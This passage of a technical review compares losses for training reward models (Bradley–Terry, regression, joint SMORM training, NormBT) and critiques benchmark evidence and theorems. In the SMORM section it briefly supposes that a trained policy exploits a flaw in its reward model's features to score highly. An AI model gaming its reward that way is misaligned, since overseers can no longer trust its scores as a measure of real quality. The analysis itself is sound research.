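| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3 small | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |

Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 points that Wang and colleagues found. Ahrabian and colleagues' own results don't support their suggestion that the gap shrinks for stronger models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, and might close at 70 billion parameters. Gemma's gap of 15.8 points is larger than average, and the largest gap, 28.2 points, is for Falcon3 10B, the biggest model they trained. Most of the smallest gaps are for models with fewer than three billion parameters, which do poorly with both methods.

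A more likely explanation is that many of the Bradley–Terry runs failed. In RewardBench's easy Chat category, every regression model scored at least 84%, while seven Bradley–Terry models scored below 65%, one of them at chance. The plain Bradley–Terry model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 preferences got about 15% of RewardBench pairs wrong, while the version in the 40-model study, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, got nearly a third wrong.

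Ahrabian and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry runs were unstable and prone to overfitting. They trained the Bradley–Terry models for one pass over their data (roughly 100 updates) and the regression models for two passes over a larger dataset (roughly 600 updates). They also chose the attribute weights using the preference validation set, so the regression results depend partly on comparisons.

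The study is still useful to someone with a small dataset and little time for tuning. With a fairly standard recipe, regression produced a usable reward model from nearly every base model above three billion parameters, and Bradley–Terry did not. But the results don't show that a well-tuned Bradley–Terry model would be 13 points worse.

### When the test favors one kind of label

Wang and colleagues describe their experiment as the first head-to-head comparison on adequately matched data. Bansal and colleagues had run a similar experiment a year earlier. They sampled five answers from the chatbot Alpaca-7B for each of 5,200 instructions, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce 24,600 ratings for $150 and 46,500 comparisons for $600. They trained a regression model on the ratings and a Bradley–Terry model on the comparisons, leaving out ties.

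For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the regression model won 39.2%, and those picked by the Bradley–Terry model won 45.1%. When the judges rated each answer separately, the gains over unselected answers were 5.0 points for regression and 4.3 for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry's 5.9-point lead in direct comparisons is about two standard errors, while regression's 0.7-point lead in the ratings is well within the noise.

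The judging method could matter because ratings and comparisons often disagreed. With ties counted as a verdict, they agreed on only 40.6% of pairs for human annotators and 42.0% for GPT-3.5. Given how often each verdict occurred, chance alone would produce agreement of 33% for the humans and 38% for GPT-3.5. Most disagreements involved a tie in one of the labels, but the two human labels favored opposite answers in 14% of pairs. The much higher correlation in HelpSteer2 may be partly because its annotators gave both labels in one sitting, with both answers in front of them.

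Bansal and colleagues found the same dependence on the judging method after converting the ratings into comparisons for training. This suggests that the dependence comes from what annotators attend to when they rate or compare, not from the choice between squared error and Bradley–Terry. RewardBench and Arena Hard both use comparisons, so they may favor models trained on comparisons, which makes regression's strong RewardBench scores more impressive.

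Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches for their video reward models, using scores and preferences from the same annotators. Bradley–Terry was more accurate than regression at every dataset size. They attribute this to annotators noticing differences between videos with the same score. They again measured accuracy by agreement with preferences, so the regression model had to predict a kind of label it had not trained on.

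### Two losses on the same ratings

To isolate the effect of the loss, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, kept the numerical labels fixed. They compared ordinary regression with regression on the differences between answers to the same prompt:

loss = [(score₁ − score₂) − (rating₁ − rating₂)]²

This loss measures only the error in the gap between two scores. Using it for all pairs is equivalent to ordinary regression with a free constant for each prompt. Like Bradley–Terry, it therefore ignores the level of the scores, but it keeps the size of the gaps between ratings.

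Lee and colleagues assume that a rating is the sum of a part that depends on the answer, a part that depends only on the prompt, and noise. The prompt part could come from a lenient annotator or an easy question. If the reward model can't represent the prompt part, ordinary regression may distort the scores of individual answers to fit it, and more data won't remove the error. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels the prompt part exactly.

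But the level of the ratings can also be informative. Suppose a language model nearly always cites a source on some prompts and almost never does on others. Comparisons within a prompt rarely show whether citations make an answer better, because usually both answers have one or neither does. Ordinary regression can learn that they do from the higher ratings on prompts where the answers cite sources, as long as those ratings aren't higher for some other reason.

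The researchers tested this trade-off in a simulation where only 2% of the sampled answers to each prompt were of its less common type. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one. With no prompt effect, ordinary regression had slightly lower regret, by 0.004. As the prompt effect grew, regression on differences came to have lower regret, by as much as 0.249. In this simulation, ignoring a prompt effect therefore raised regret much more than using the level reduced it. But when the less common type never appeared, ordinary regression did far better, because the differences contained no information about that type.

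Their experiment with language models used 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers to each from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Three existing reward models provided the ratings, and the team trained a linear layer on frozen features with each loss. With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, regression on differences chose better answers whichever reward model supplied the ratings. With 512 per prompt, it reduced regret by 10% to 24%.

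Those numbers are realistic when a model supplies the ratings, but not when people do. HelpSteer2 has two rated answers per prompt, and Lee and colleagues found that differences had no consistent advantage with so few answers. Their theory is also limited to squared error and doesn't cover the logistic loss of Bradley–Terry. They tried a Bradley–Terry loss in one experiment, where the reward model guided a step-by-step search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With that loss, the search solved 16 of 100 problems using a linear scorer and 13 using a small neural network, compared with 15 and 10 for ordinary regression. These gaps are too small to favor either loss.

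## Does training on both ratings and comparisons help?

Wang and colleagues trained the best reward model in HelpSteer2-Preference, a single network, first on ratings and then on comparisons, so the second stage could undo some of what the model learned in the first. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, released in July 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026, introduces SMORM, which trains on both kinds of label at once.

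### One network with two outputs

SMORM gives a language model two output layers that read the same hidden state. The first produces an ordinary Bradley–Terry score s. The second predicts a rating for each attribute, such as the five in HelpSteer2. The loss is the sum of the two usual losses:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + Σ (predicted rating − rating)²

where the sum runs over the attributes. Each part is averaged over its own dataset, so the rated answers and the compared answers can come from different prompts. Both parts change the shared network, but each output layer learns only from its own labels.

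After training, a developer can use the Bradley–Terry score alone (SMORM-F), the average of the predicted ratings (SMORM-L), or the average of those two numbers (SMORM-M). A single pass through the network gives all three. The rating output keeps its fixed scale, so the developer can still use it to filter data.

Averaging the two outputs mixes different units. Suppose one answer has a Bradley–Terry score of 6 and an average rating of 2, and another has a score of 2 and a rating of 3. The averages are 4 and 2.5, so the wider-ranging Bradley–Terry score decides the order. SMORM-L has a different weakness because it counts verbosity as much as correctness.

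SMORM weights the two losses equally by default. When the team varied the weight on the rating loss from 0.01 to 10, joint training beat separate training for both outputs, except that the rating output fell slightly behind at 0.01 and the Bradley–Terry output did at 10. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), which applies a classification loss and a regression loss to the same ratings, learns the two weights during training instead.

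### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

The SMORM team wanted a reward model that stays reliable when a policy is trained on prompts unlike the reward model's training data. They built it on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, using comparisons from Skywork80K and ratings from HelpSteer2, and kept only the rated answers that also appeared in Skywork80K. They took the prompts for the experiment from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, using 20,000 for PPO and holding out 1,000 for evaluation. The policy was the same Gemma model, and the gold reward model was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. For best-of-N, N went up to 405.

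The baselines compared with SMORM included a plain Bradley–Terry model, GRM (which adds a text-generation loss to Bradley–Terry) and ODIN (which learns separate scores for quality and length). GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-N as N grew. ODIN had the opposite pattern. SMORM-F and SMORM-M had similar scores and did best in both tests.

The team also trained a Bradley–Terry model and a regression model separately and averaged their scores. This combination beat GRM and ODIN, but in best-of-N it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone. The team blames the weak regression model. With hundreds of answers to choose from, a weak model has a good chance of overrating one badly enough to make it the winner.

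The two separate networks learned from the same kinds of label as SMORM, so access to ratings alone was not enough to produce the improvement. It also mattered that the ratings shaped the features used to compute the Bradley–Terry score.

With a Mistral 7B reward model, plain Bradley–Terry and GRM no longer showed clear signs of overoptimisation on the unfamiliar prompts. SMORM still did better, and its lead over GRM was larger than on familiar prompts.

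The team then had GPT-4o compare trained policies on 500 prompts. With 40,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons and HelpSteer2 ratings, the SMORM-F policy beat the plain Bradley–Terry policy in 75.7% of cases and lost in 23.8%. With 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback ratings, it won 71.3% and lost 28.0%. Those margins are far larger than sampling error. However, the team ran PPO without the usual KL penalty, and the lead might shrink with one. They also asked GPT-4o to consider level of detail and did not correct for length.

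To explain the result, the team scored the policies' answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Training against plain Bradley–Terry raised only complexity and verbosity, while training against SMORM-F raised all five. But the scores came from SMORM's own rating output, which shares a network with the reward used to train the SMORM-F policy. If that policy exploited a flaw in the shared features, both outputs could have scored it highly, so an independent rater would provide better evidence.

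### The benchmark gains

Joint training also improved both outputs on RewardBench. The table compares each output with a model trained on that kind of label alone.

| Base model and data | Comparisons only | Joint, Bradley–Terry output | Ratings only | Joint, rating output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
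| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The rating output gained more in every row, partly because its starting scores were low. The team took the comparisons-only figures from the earlier GRM paper instead of retraining those models, so differences in training may account for some of the other output's gain.

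The paper reports that a 7B model beat a 70B one, 89.0 to 88.8, but the 70B model was an older regression model trained on HelpSteer2. Later 70B regression models from Wang and colleagues, which used the same ratings and a newer base model, scored 92.4 and 93.0.

The 7B model also used a better way of combining the ratings. The SMORM team took a gating layer, which sets the weight of each attribute, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced the reward model ArmoRM, and trained it on comparisons. On the same two datasets, a Mistral 7B model scored 66.0 with ratings alone and 79.9 with joint training and equal weights, so the weighting seems to account for about 9 of the 23 points gained. An 8B version of SMORM scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, using 20,000 rated answers where ArmoRM used 585,000.

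### What the theorems establish

The SMORM paper links the two losses by bounding the error in predicted preferences. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so an error of x in the score gap changes the predicted probability by at most x/4. The paper then bounds the average error in the gap by √(2 × average squared error). This is too small if the errors on two answers tend to go in opposite directions. A model that overrates one answer by a point and underrates the other by a point has an average squared error of 1, but its gap is off by 2, not 1.41. A bound that always holds is

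average error in probability ≤ ½ × √(average squared error)

If the typical error is half a point, predicted preferences are off by at most 25 percentage points on average. Accurate preferences do not guarantee accurate scores, because adding a constant to every score raises the squared error without changing any predicted preference.

Another theorem concerns the two outputs of a trained SMORM model. It gives the average predicted rating a floor that rises with the Bradley–Terry score:

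average rating ≥ c × s − ε

Here c is positive if the ratings tend to rise with s, and ε is a constant slack term. The team uses this to explain why SMORM-F does as well as SMORM-M, since a high Bradley–Terry score would ensure a fairly high rating.

The theorem is informative only if the slack ε is small, because an inequality of this form always holds if ε is large enough. The theorem assumes bounded features, which keep both outputs within fixed limits. Suppose both outputs stay between −10 and 10, and c is 0.2. The rating is then at least −10 and c × s is at most 2, so a slack of 12 is enough even if both output layers have random weights.

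The proof gives little reason to expect that. Its formula for the slack, ε, divides by the square root of the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction. The team argues that this variance is positive, but also says that the hidden state has more dimensions than the data fill, which would make the variance zero or close to zero. A variance of 0.0001 would multiply the slack by 100. On a scale from 0 to 4, a floor far below zero gives no information about an answer.

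A higher floor also doesn't guarantee a higher rating. Suppose c is 0.2 and ε is 1. An answer with s = 10 has a floor of 1 and an answer with s = 5 has a floor of 0, but the first answer's rating could be 1.2 and the second's 1.8. The proof also implies a ceiling of c × s + ε, so the order is certain only when the Bradley–Terry scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 10 points here. The proof treats the features as fixed and would apply equally to two output layers fitted separately on a frozen network, so it can't explain why training the network jointly helps.

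The paper's last theorem, on joint training, is essentially a formal version of the idea that more labels help. Under the theorem, both outputs become more accurate because the second set of labels adds Fisher information about the shared weights. This assumes that one setting of those weights is right for both kinds of label. If the network cannot fit both, the second loss can pull the first output away from its best fit. The theorem also does not cover pairs made from the same ratings, because adding their information would count the same labels twice.

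### Adding a classification term

Ratings can be as simple as a verdict of right or wrong. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, combined such verdicts with Bradley–Terry to train a seven-billion-parameter reward model called Eurus. Much of its data came from UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems that pairs right solutions with wrong ones. For those pairs, the loss is

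−log σ(r_right − r_wrong) − log σ(r_right) − log σ(−r_wrong)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. Because σ(−x) equals 1 − σ(x), the other two are exactly the classification loss, which pushes the scores of right solutions above zero and those of wrong ones below it. Yuan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss alone for general chat and safety data, where the preferred answer is only better than the rejected one.

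The idea came from training policies. DPO lowered the average score of a seven-billion-parameter policy from 46.5 to 44.5, while two other preference methods, KTO and NCA, raised it to 48.8 and 48.1. The implicit rewards of correct solutions fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under KTO and NCA. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the level of the reward matters for reasoning, where few of the possible answers are correct.

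This reasoning does not carry over directly to a separate reward model. In DPO, a negative implicit reward means that the policy has become less likely to write the answer, which is harmful if the answer is right. A separate reward model can lower all its scores for a problem by the same amount without affecting which solution it picks. The case for the extra term therefore rests on the ablation, in which the team removed each part of the loss in turn:

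| Loss for UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench average | Reasoning | Chat-Hard | Safety | AutoJ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82.4 | 87.0 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Bradley–Terry only | 78.3 | 77.5 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Classification only | 80.8 | 84.2 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 65.6 | 72.6 |

Adding the classification term to Bradley–Terry raised the Reasoning score by 9.5 points, and training on classification alone raised it by 6.7. The case for keeping Bradley–Terry alongside classification is weaker, because adding it raised the RewardBench average by 1.6 points, mostly through the small Chat-Hard category, and lowered the Safety score by 3.1. On AutoJ and MT-Bench, which measure agreement with human judgments, all three versions scored within about a point of one another. Each result appears to come from a single training run.

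The classification term may help by putting solutions to different problems on the same scale. Bradley–Terry compares a right solution only with a wrong solution to the same problem. Classification trains the model to score all right solutions above zero and all wrong ones below it, so a right answer in algebra should also outscore a wrong answer in geometry. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts improved both kinds of reward model in their simulations.

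*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) later used the released Eurus model as one of its reward models, but did not further test the loss used to train it.

### New labels or a better loss

A joint model could do better because the second set of labels adds new information, or because the combined loss makes better use of the first set. Most of the SMORM results don't show which explanation is right, because the joint model was trained on two datasets and most of the models it was compared with were trained on one.

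HelpSteer2-Preference gives some support to the first explanation. In its two-stage training, a Bradley–Terry stage on pairs converted from the ratings did not raise the score, while using newly collected preferences raised it by 0.7 points.

One SMORM result is hard to explain by the information in the added ratings alone. On held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons, a plain Bradley–Terry model's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.1% when its training data grew from 40,000 to 400,000 comparisons. Adding HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated answers raised accuracy further, to 76.0%. If information were the only cause, those 20,000 answers from another dataset would have to be more informative than the 360,000 extra comparisons from the test's own source. The rating loss may also have reduced overfitting, or the plain model may have been poorly tuned.

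The SMORM team ran a more direct test on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They made the pairs from the ratings, so the joint model had no new labels. With UltraFeedback, regression alone scored 50.0 on RewardBench, Bradley–Terry alone scored 52.9, and the joint model's rating output scored 56.3. With HelpSteer2, regression alone scored 51.3 and the joint model scored 56.8. These gains are weak evidence for the combined loss, because random guessing scores 50 and the test mostly compares training runs that failed. The joint HelpSteer2 model got only 50.7% right in the easy Chat category, although Ahrabian and colleagues obtained usable regression models from nearly every base model above three billion parameters.

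The Eurus ablation is better evidence that the loss can matter, because its models worked and all three versions used the same data. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from advertising. It compared models trained on the same data to predict ad clicks, using either the classification loss alone or the classification loss plus a pairwise logistic loss. Adding the pairwise loss improved the ranking and even lowered the classification loss on both training and new data. In Tencent's advertising system, the combination raised the value of sales by 0.70% in one setting and 1.26% in another.

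Lin and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of clicks. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of a click to an ad the user ignored and a 5% chance to one the user clicked. The gradient that lowers the ignored ad's score is only 0.02 under the classification loss, but 0.28 under the pairwise loss. The benefit grew as clicks became rarer. Preference pairs contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to them, although it could apply to rare user reactions.

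When answers have numerical ratings, adding a loss on the difference between two answers' scores requires no new labels. It gives more weight to the part of the squared error that determines the ranking. In earlier work reviewed by Lee and colleagues, pairwise losses built from numerical scores helped in mathematical reasoning and in ranking speech by quality, but did not consistently help on Atari games.

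Training four reward models from the same base model and on the same answers would separate the two explanations. The first would use regression on the ratings, and the second would use Bradley–Terry on pairs made from those ratings. The third would use both losses on the same ratings and pairs. The fourth would also use both losses, but would replace the converted pairs with preferences that annotators gave separately. If the third model beat the first two, the gain would come from combining the losses. Any further gain from the fourth would come from the new preferences. A fifth model, trained on a second round of ratings instead of preferences, would test whether comparisons add anything that more ratings would not.

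Each model would need its own tuning and several random seeds, because the reported differences are often no larger than the variation between runs. The policies trained with each reward model should also be compared at the same KL divergence, since two reward models can rank benchmark answers equally well but give different score gaps. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference already contain the labels for the first four.

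## What do other loss comparisons and trained policies show?

Few experiments hold the labels fixed and change only the loss, but two teams published such experiments in 2024. In both teams' results, Bradley–Terry did at least as well as every alternative and beat the losses that score one answer at a time.

### Fixed labels, different losses

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 preference pairs with eight losses. Seven of them depend only on d, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Besides plain Bradley–Terry, the team tried these:

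- Focal loss multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by (1 − σ(d))^γ, so pairs that the model already orders well count for even less. A variant reduces the weight only when the order is right.
- Hinge loss, max(0, m − d), stops pushing once the gap reaches m.
- Margin squared error, (d − m)², pulls every gap towards the same size m.
- A tempered logarithm caps the loss on badly misordered pairs, so mislabeled ones do less damage.
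- A temperature divides d by a constant before the sigmoid.

The eighth loss is the ordinary classification loss on single answers.

| Loss | RewardBench average | Chat | Average of the other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Focal, variant | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
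| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.0 |
| Classification | 87.6 | 74.9 | 91.9 |

The six alternatives that use score gaps are all within 1.5 points of Bradley–Terry, and the paper gives one result for each. Such differences mean little, because the Chat score moved by 1.5 points even in the temperature version, which only divides the score gap d by a constant. The network can undo that change by rescaling its last layer.

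The classification loss is 6.2 points behind, a gap too large to attribute to noise. Most of the gap comes from Chat, while on Safety the classification loss had the highest score of all eight, 94.0. Unequal opponents could explain this pattern. About 59,500 of the pairs came from the Magpie datasets, in which one model, usually a large Llama 3.1, wrote both answers. Other pairs contained answers from much weaker models, so a rejected Magpie answer could easily be better than a chosen answer from elsewhere. A classifier must still score the rejected answer below zero and the chosen one above it. In the safety data, by contrast, the label mostly describes the answer itself, because refusing a harmful request is right whatever the other answer was. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report a single learning rate for the Gemma model, so poor tuning could also have hurt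 the classifier.

Another flaw in the experiment is that about 5,000 training prompts may have overlapped with RewardBench. Any overlap would have affected all eight losses. Removing those prompts raised the Bradley–Terry score to 94.3, but the team did not report new results for the other losses.

*AceMath* (2024) describes a similar test for mathematics. Its developers collected six solutions, some right and some wrong, to each of 356,000 problems. Their usual loss averages the Bradley–Terry loss over every pair of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They compared it with training on separate pairs, classifying single solutions, and regressing on the right-or-wrong labels. Each reward model then picked one of eight solutions to each problem from seven datasets. The eight were drawn from 64 solutions written by eight language models.

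A seven-billion-parameter reward model chose a correct solution 67.4% of the time when trained with the averaged Bradley–Terry loss and 67.3% when trained on separate pairs. Classification and regression both scored between 66.7% and 67.0%. With 72 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry reached 69.5% and classification 68.7%. Majority voting scored 65.0%, and a perfect chooser would have scored 77.2%. The two forms of Bradley–Terry have nearly the same objective, but the averaged form, which scores each solution once and reuses the score in all its pairs, took less than a third of the training time.

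A lead of 0.5 to 0.9 points is about as large as the effect of other choices. For example, starting from a different seven-billion-parameter model lowered the score by 0.5 points. The developers averaged over 100 random draws of the eight solutions, which removes luck from the test but not from the training. Their data also favored Bradley–Terry, because they dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, which Bradley–Terry can't use.

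Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite for Eurus, where classification beat Bradley–Terry by 6.7 points on RewardBench's Reasoning category. But scores on the mathematics in that category are poor predictors of how well a reward model chooses solutions. Each pair contains a human-written solution and a wrong one from GPT-4, and *AceMath* lists several reward models that got more than 94% of these pairs right but found the correct solution among ten candidates only 17% to 37% of the time. The *AceMath* comparison is therefore more relevant to best-of-N in mathematics.

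### Later comparisons

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, tuning the learning rate separately for several forms of Bradley–Terry. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the plain loss averaged 72.2 on RewardBench, the margin form 71.2, the scaled form 72.5 and label smoothing 70.0. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 74.7, 74.2, 74.8 and 74.4, in the same order. The paper prints 75.2 for the plain loss on Llama, but its four category scores average 74.7. The scaled form led by 0.3 points on Gemma and 0.1 on Llama, compared with 1.2 in HelpSteer2-Preference.

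*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result for released reward models based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. None of the versions with a modified loss had a higher average across seven benchmarks than the original Bradley–Terry model. One of them, LDL-Reward, scored 0.7 points higher than the original on RewardBench but 0.2 points lower on the seven-benchmark average. Separate teams trained these models, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that small gains on RewardBench may not carry over to other benchmarks.

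The difference was larger in robotics, where *Robometer* (2026) replaces Bradley–Terry with a binary classifier that takes two videos of a robot in a single pass and predicts which is better. Its reward alignment score rose from 0.862 to 0.948, and its rank correlation for whole videos from 0.325 to 0.655. The developers attribute the gains mainly to letting the network compare the videos directly. That is a change of architecture, since a Bradley–Terry model scores each video separately.

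### Gradients that depend on distance

Xie and colleagues argue that pairwise losses have a problem that margins and soft labels don't address. The gradient on each score depends only on how wrong the model is, but the gradient that updates the network's weights also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers.

The last layer computes a score as r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the final token. For a single pair, the gradient with respect to w has size

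σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. Suppose a refusal and a harmful reply have hidden states 10 units apart, while a correct program and a copy with one bug are 1 unit apart. If the model gives both responses in each pair the same score, the gradients have sizes of 5 and 0.5, although the model is equally wrong about both pairs.

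For the rest of the network, the paper proves only an upper bound of the same form, and the proof assumes that a change in the weights has similar effects on answers with similar hidden states. Measurements support the idea. Gradients grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same score gap, and RewardBench's Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distances and gradients of the four categories.

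This applies to any loss on the score gap, including the hinge, tie-aware and ordered logit losses as well as Bradley–Terry, because the chain rule multiplies each loss's slope by the same distance.

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

running average distance / this pair's distance

If the running average is 5, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 5, and both gradients become 2.5. The close pair's score gap still changes more slowly, because a gradient step changes the gap by the size of the step times the distance. Considering only the last layer, the distant pair's gap changes 100 times as fast as the close pair's under plain Bradley–Terry and ten times as fast under NormBT.

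| Base model and training data | Average, Bradley–Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley–Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork pairs | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork pairs | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the theory predicts, but part of it may come from formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution puts its answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. On RM-Bench, which was designed to avoid such biases, NormBT raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.8% in mathematics and left it at chance, about 50%, for code. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25%, the average rose from 30.1% to 34.2%. NormBT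 was also better than the other forms of Bradley–Terry at picking the best of up to 402 answers, as judged by a gold reward model.

NormBT's correction could do harm on noisy data because it gives close pairs extra weight. Xie and colleagues argue that close pairs in a well-curated dataset are often hard cases with a clear right answer. But they can also be near-ties with an arbitrary winner, like the two UltraFeedback answers about Ninette de Valois. The method is also sensitive to its details. Without the running average, the first Gemma model in the table scored 67.8, well below plain Bradley–Terry.

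### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low reward variance, the variance of scores across the answers the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If nearly all the policy's answers score about the same, few are far enough from the average to change the policy much.

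Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Answer | Chance that the policy writes it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0.98 | −1 |
| Terrible | 0.1% | −1 | 0 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly, while Model B wrongly scores the terrible answer above the mediocre one. But the reward variance is 0.004 under A and nearly 1 under B. A's variance is low because most of its score range separates the likely answers from one that the policy almost never writes. In plain policy gradient, the good answer's logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. That rate is 0.006 under A and 0.50 under B, so the logit initially rises about 80 times as fast under B.

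Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misorders almost every pair. The inaccurate model in that proof succeeds because it scores one good answer far above all the others. Both results assume exact gradients, and the second applies to a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer.

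GRPO weakens the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. In a group of two good and two mediocre answers, the good ones get an advantage of 1 and the mediocre ones get −1 with either model.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They then made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, the version of REINFORCE used in HelpSteer2-Preference.

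The sixth model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. The model trained only on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.63 and ordered 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. The model trained only on UltraFeedback had a variance of 0.31 and ordered 59% of such pairs correctly, although it was more accurate than the other model on UltraFeedback. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward beat training on the gold reward.

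After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models. One of them is artificial, with perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and it helps make the correlation with accuracy negative. Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the less accurate rewards, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accurate models generally reached a given gold score with less divergence from the starting policy.

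The five trained models all used the Bradley–Terry loss, so the differences in variance came from the data. A classifier's compressed scores wouldn't necessarily do badly in such a test, because normalisation removes any compression that is the same across all answers. The result depends on how much of the reward model's range separates the answers that the policy writes.

The best reward model also depended on the policy in a second experiment, which tested four public reward models with several policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

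### When the higher-scoring reward model trains the worse policy

Reward variance may help explain why Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well but PPO results poorly. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. PPO with any reasonably good reward model from the policy's own family raised that average to about 60.3, the score of a DPO policy trained on the same preference data.

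Performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same drop. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a striking example. Its developers used RLOO to train Llama 3.3 70B with three reward models of the same size:

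| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Trained on multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Earlier model from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The multilingual reward model scored best of the three on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it was the weakest. The prompts are probably part of the reason. The team trained each policy on prompts from its reward model's own dataset, and multilingual prompts may not prepare a policy well for Arena Hard.

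Answer length may also have contributed. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalizes reward models for favoring long answers, but the language model that judges Arena Hard may favor them too.

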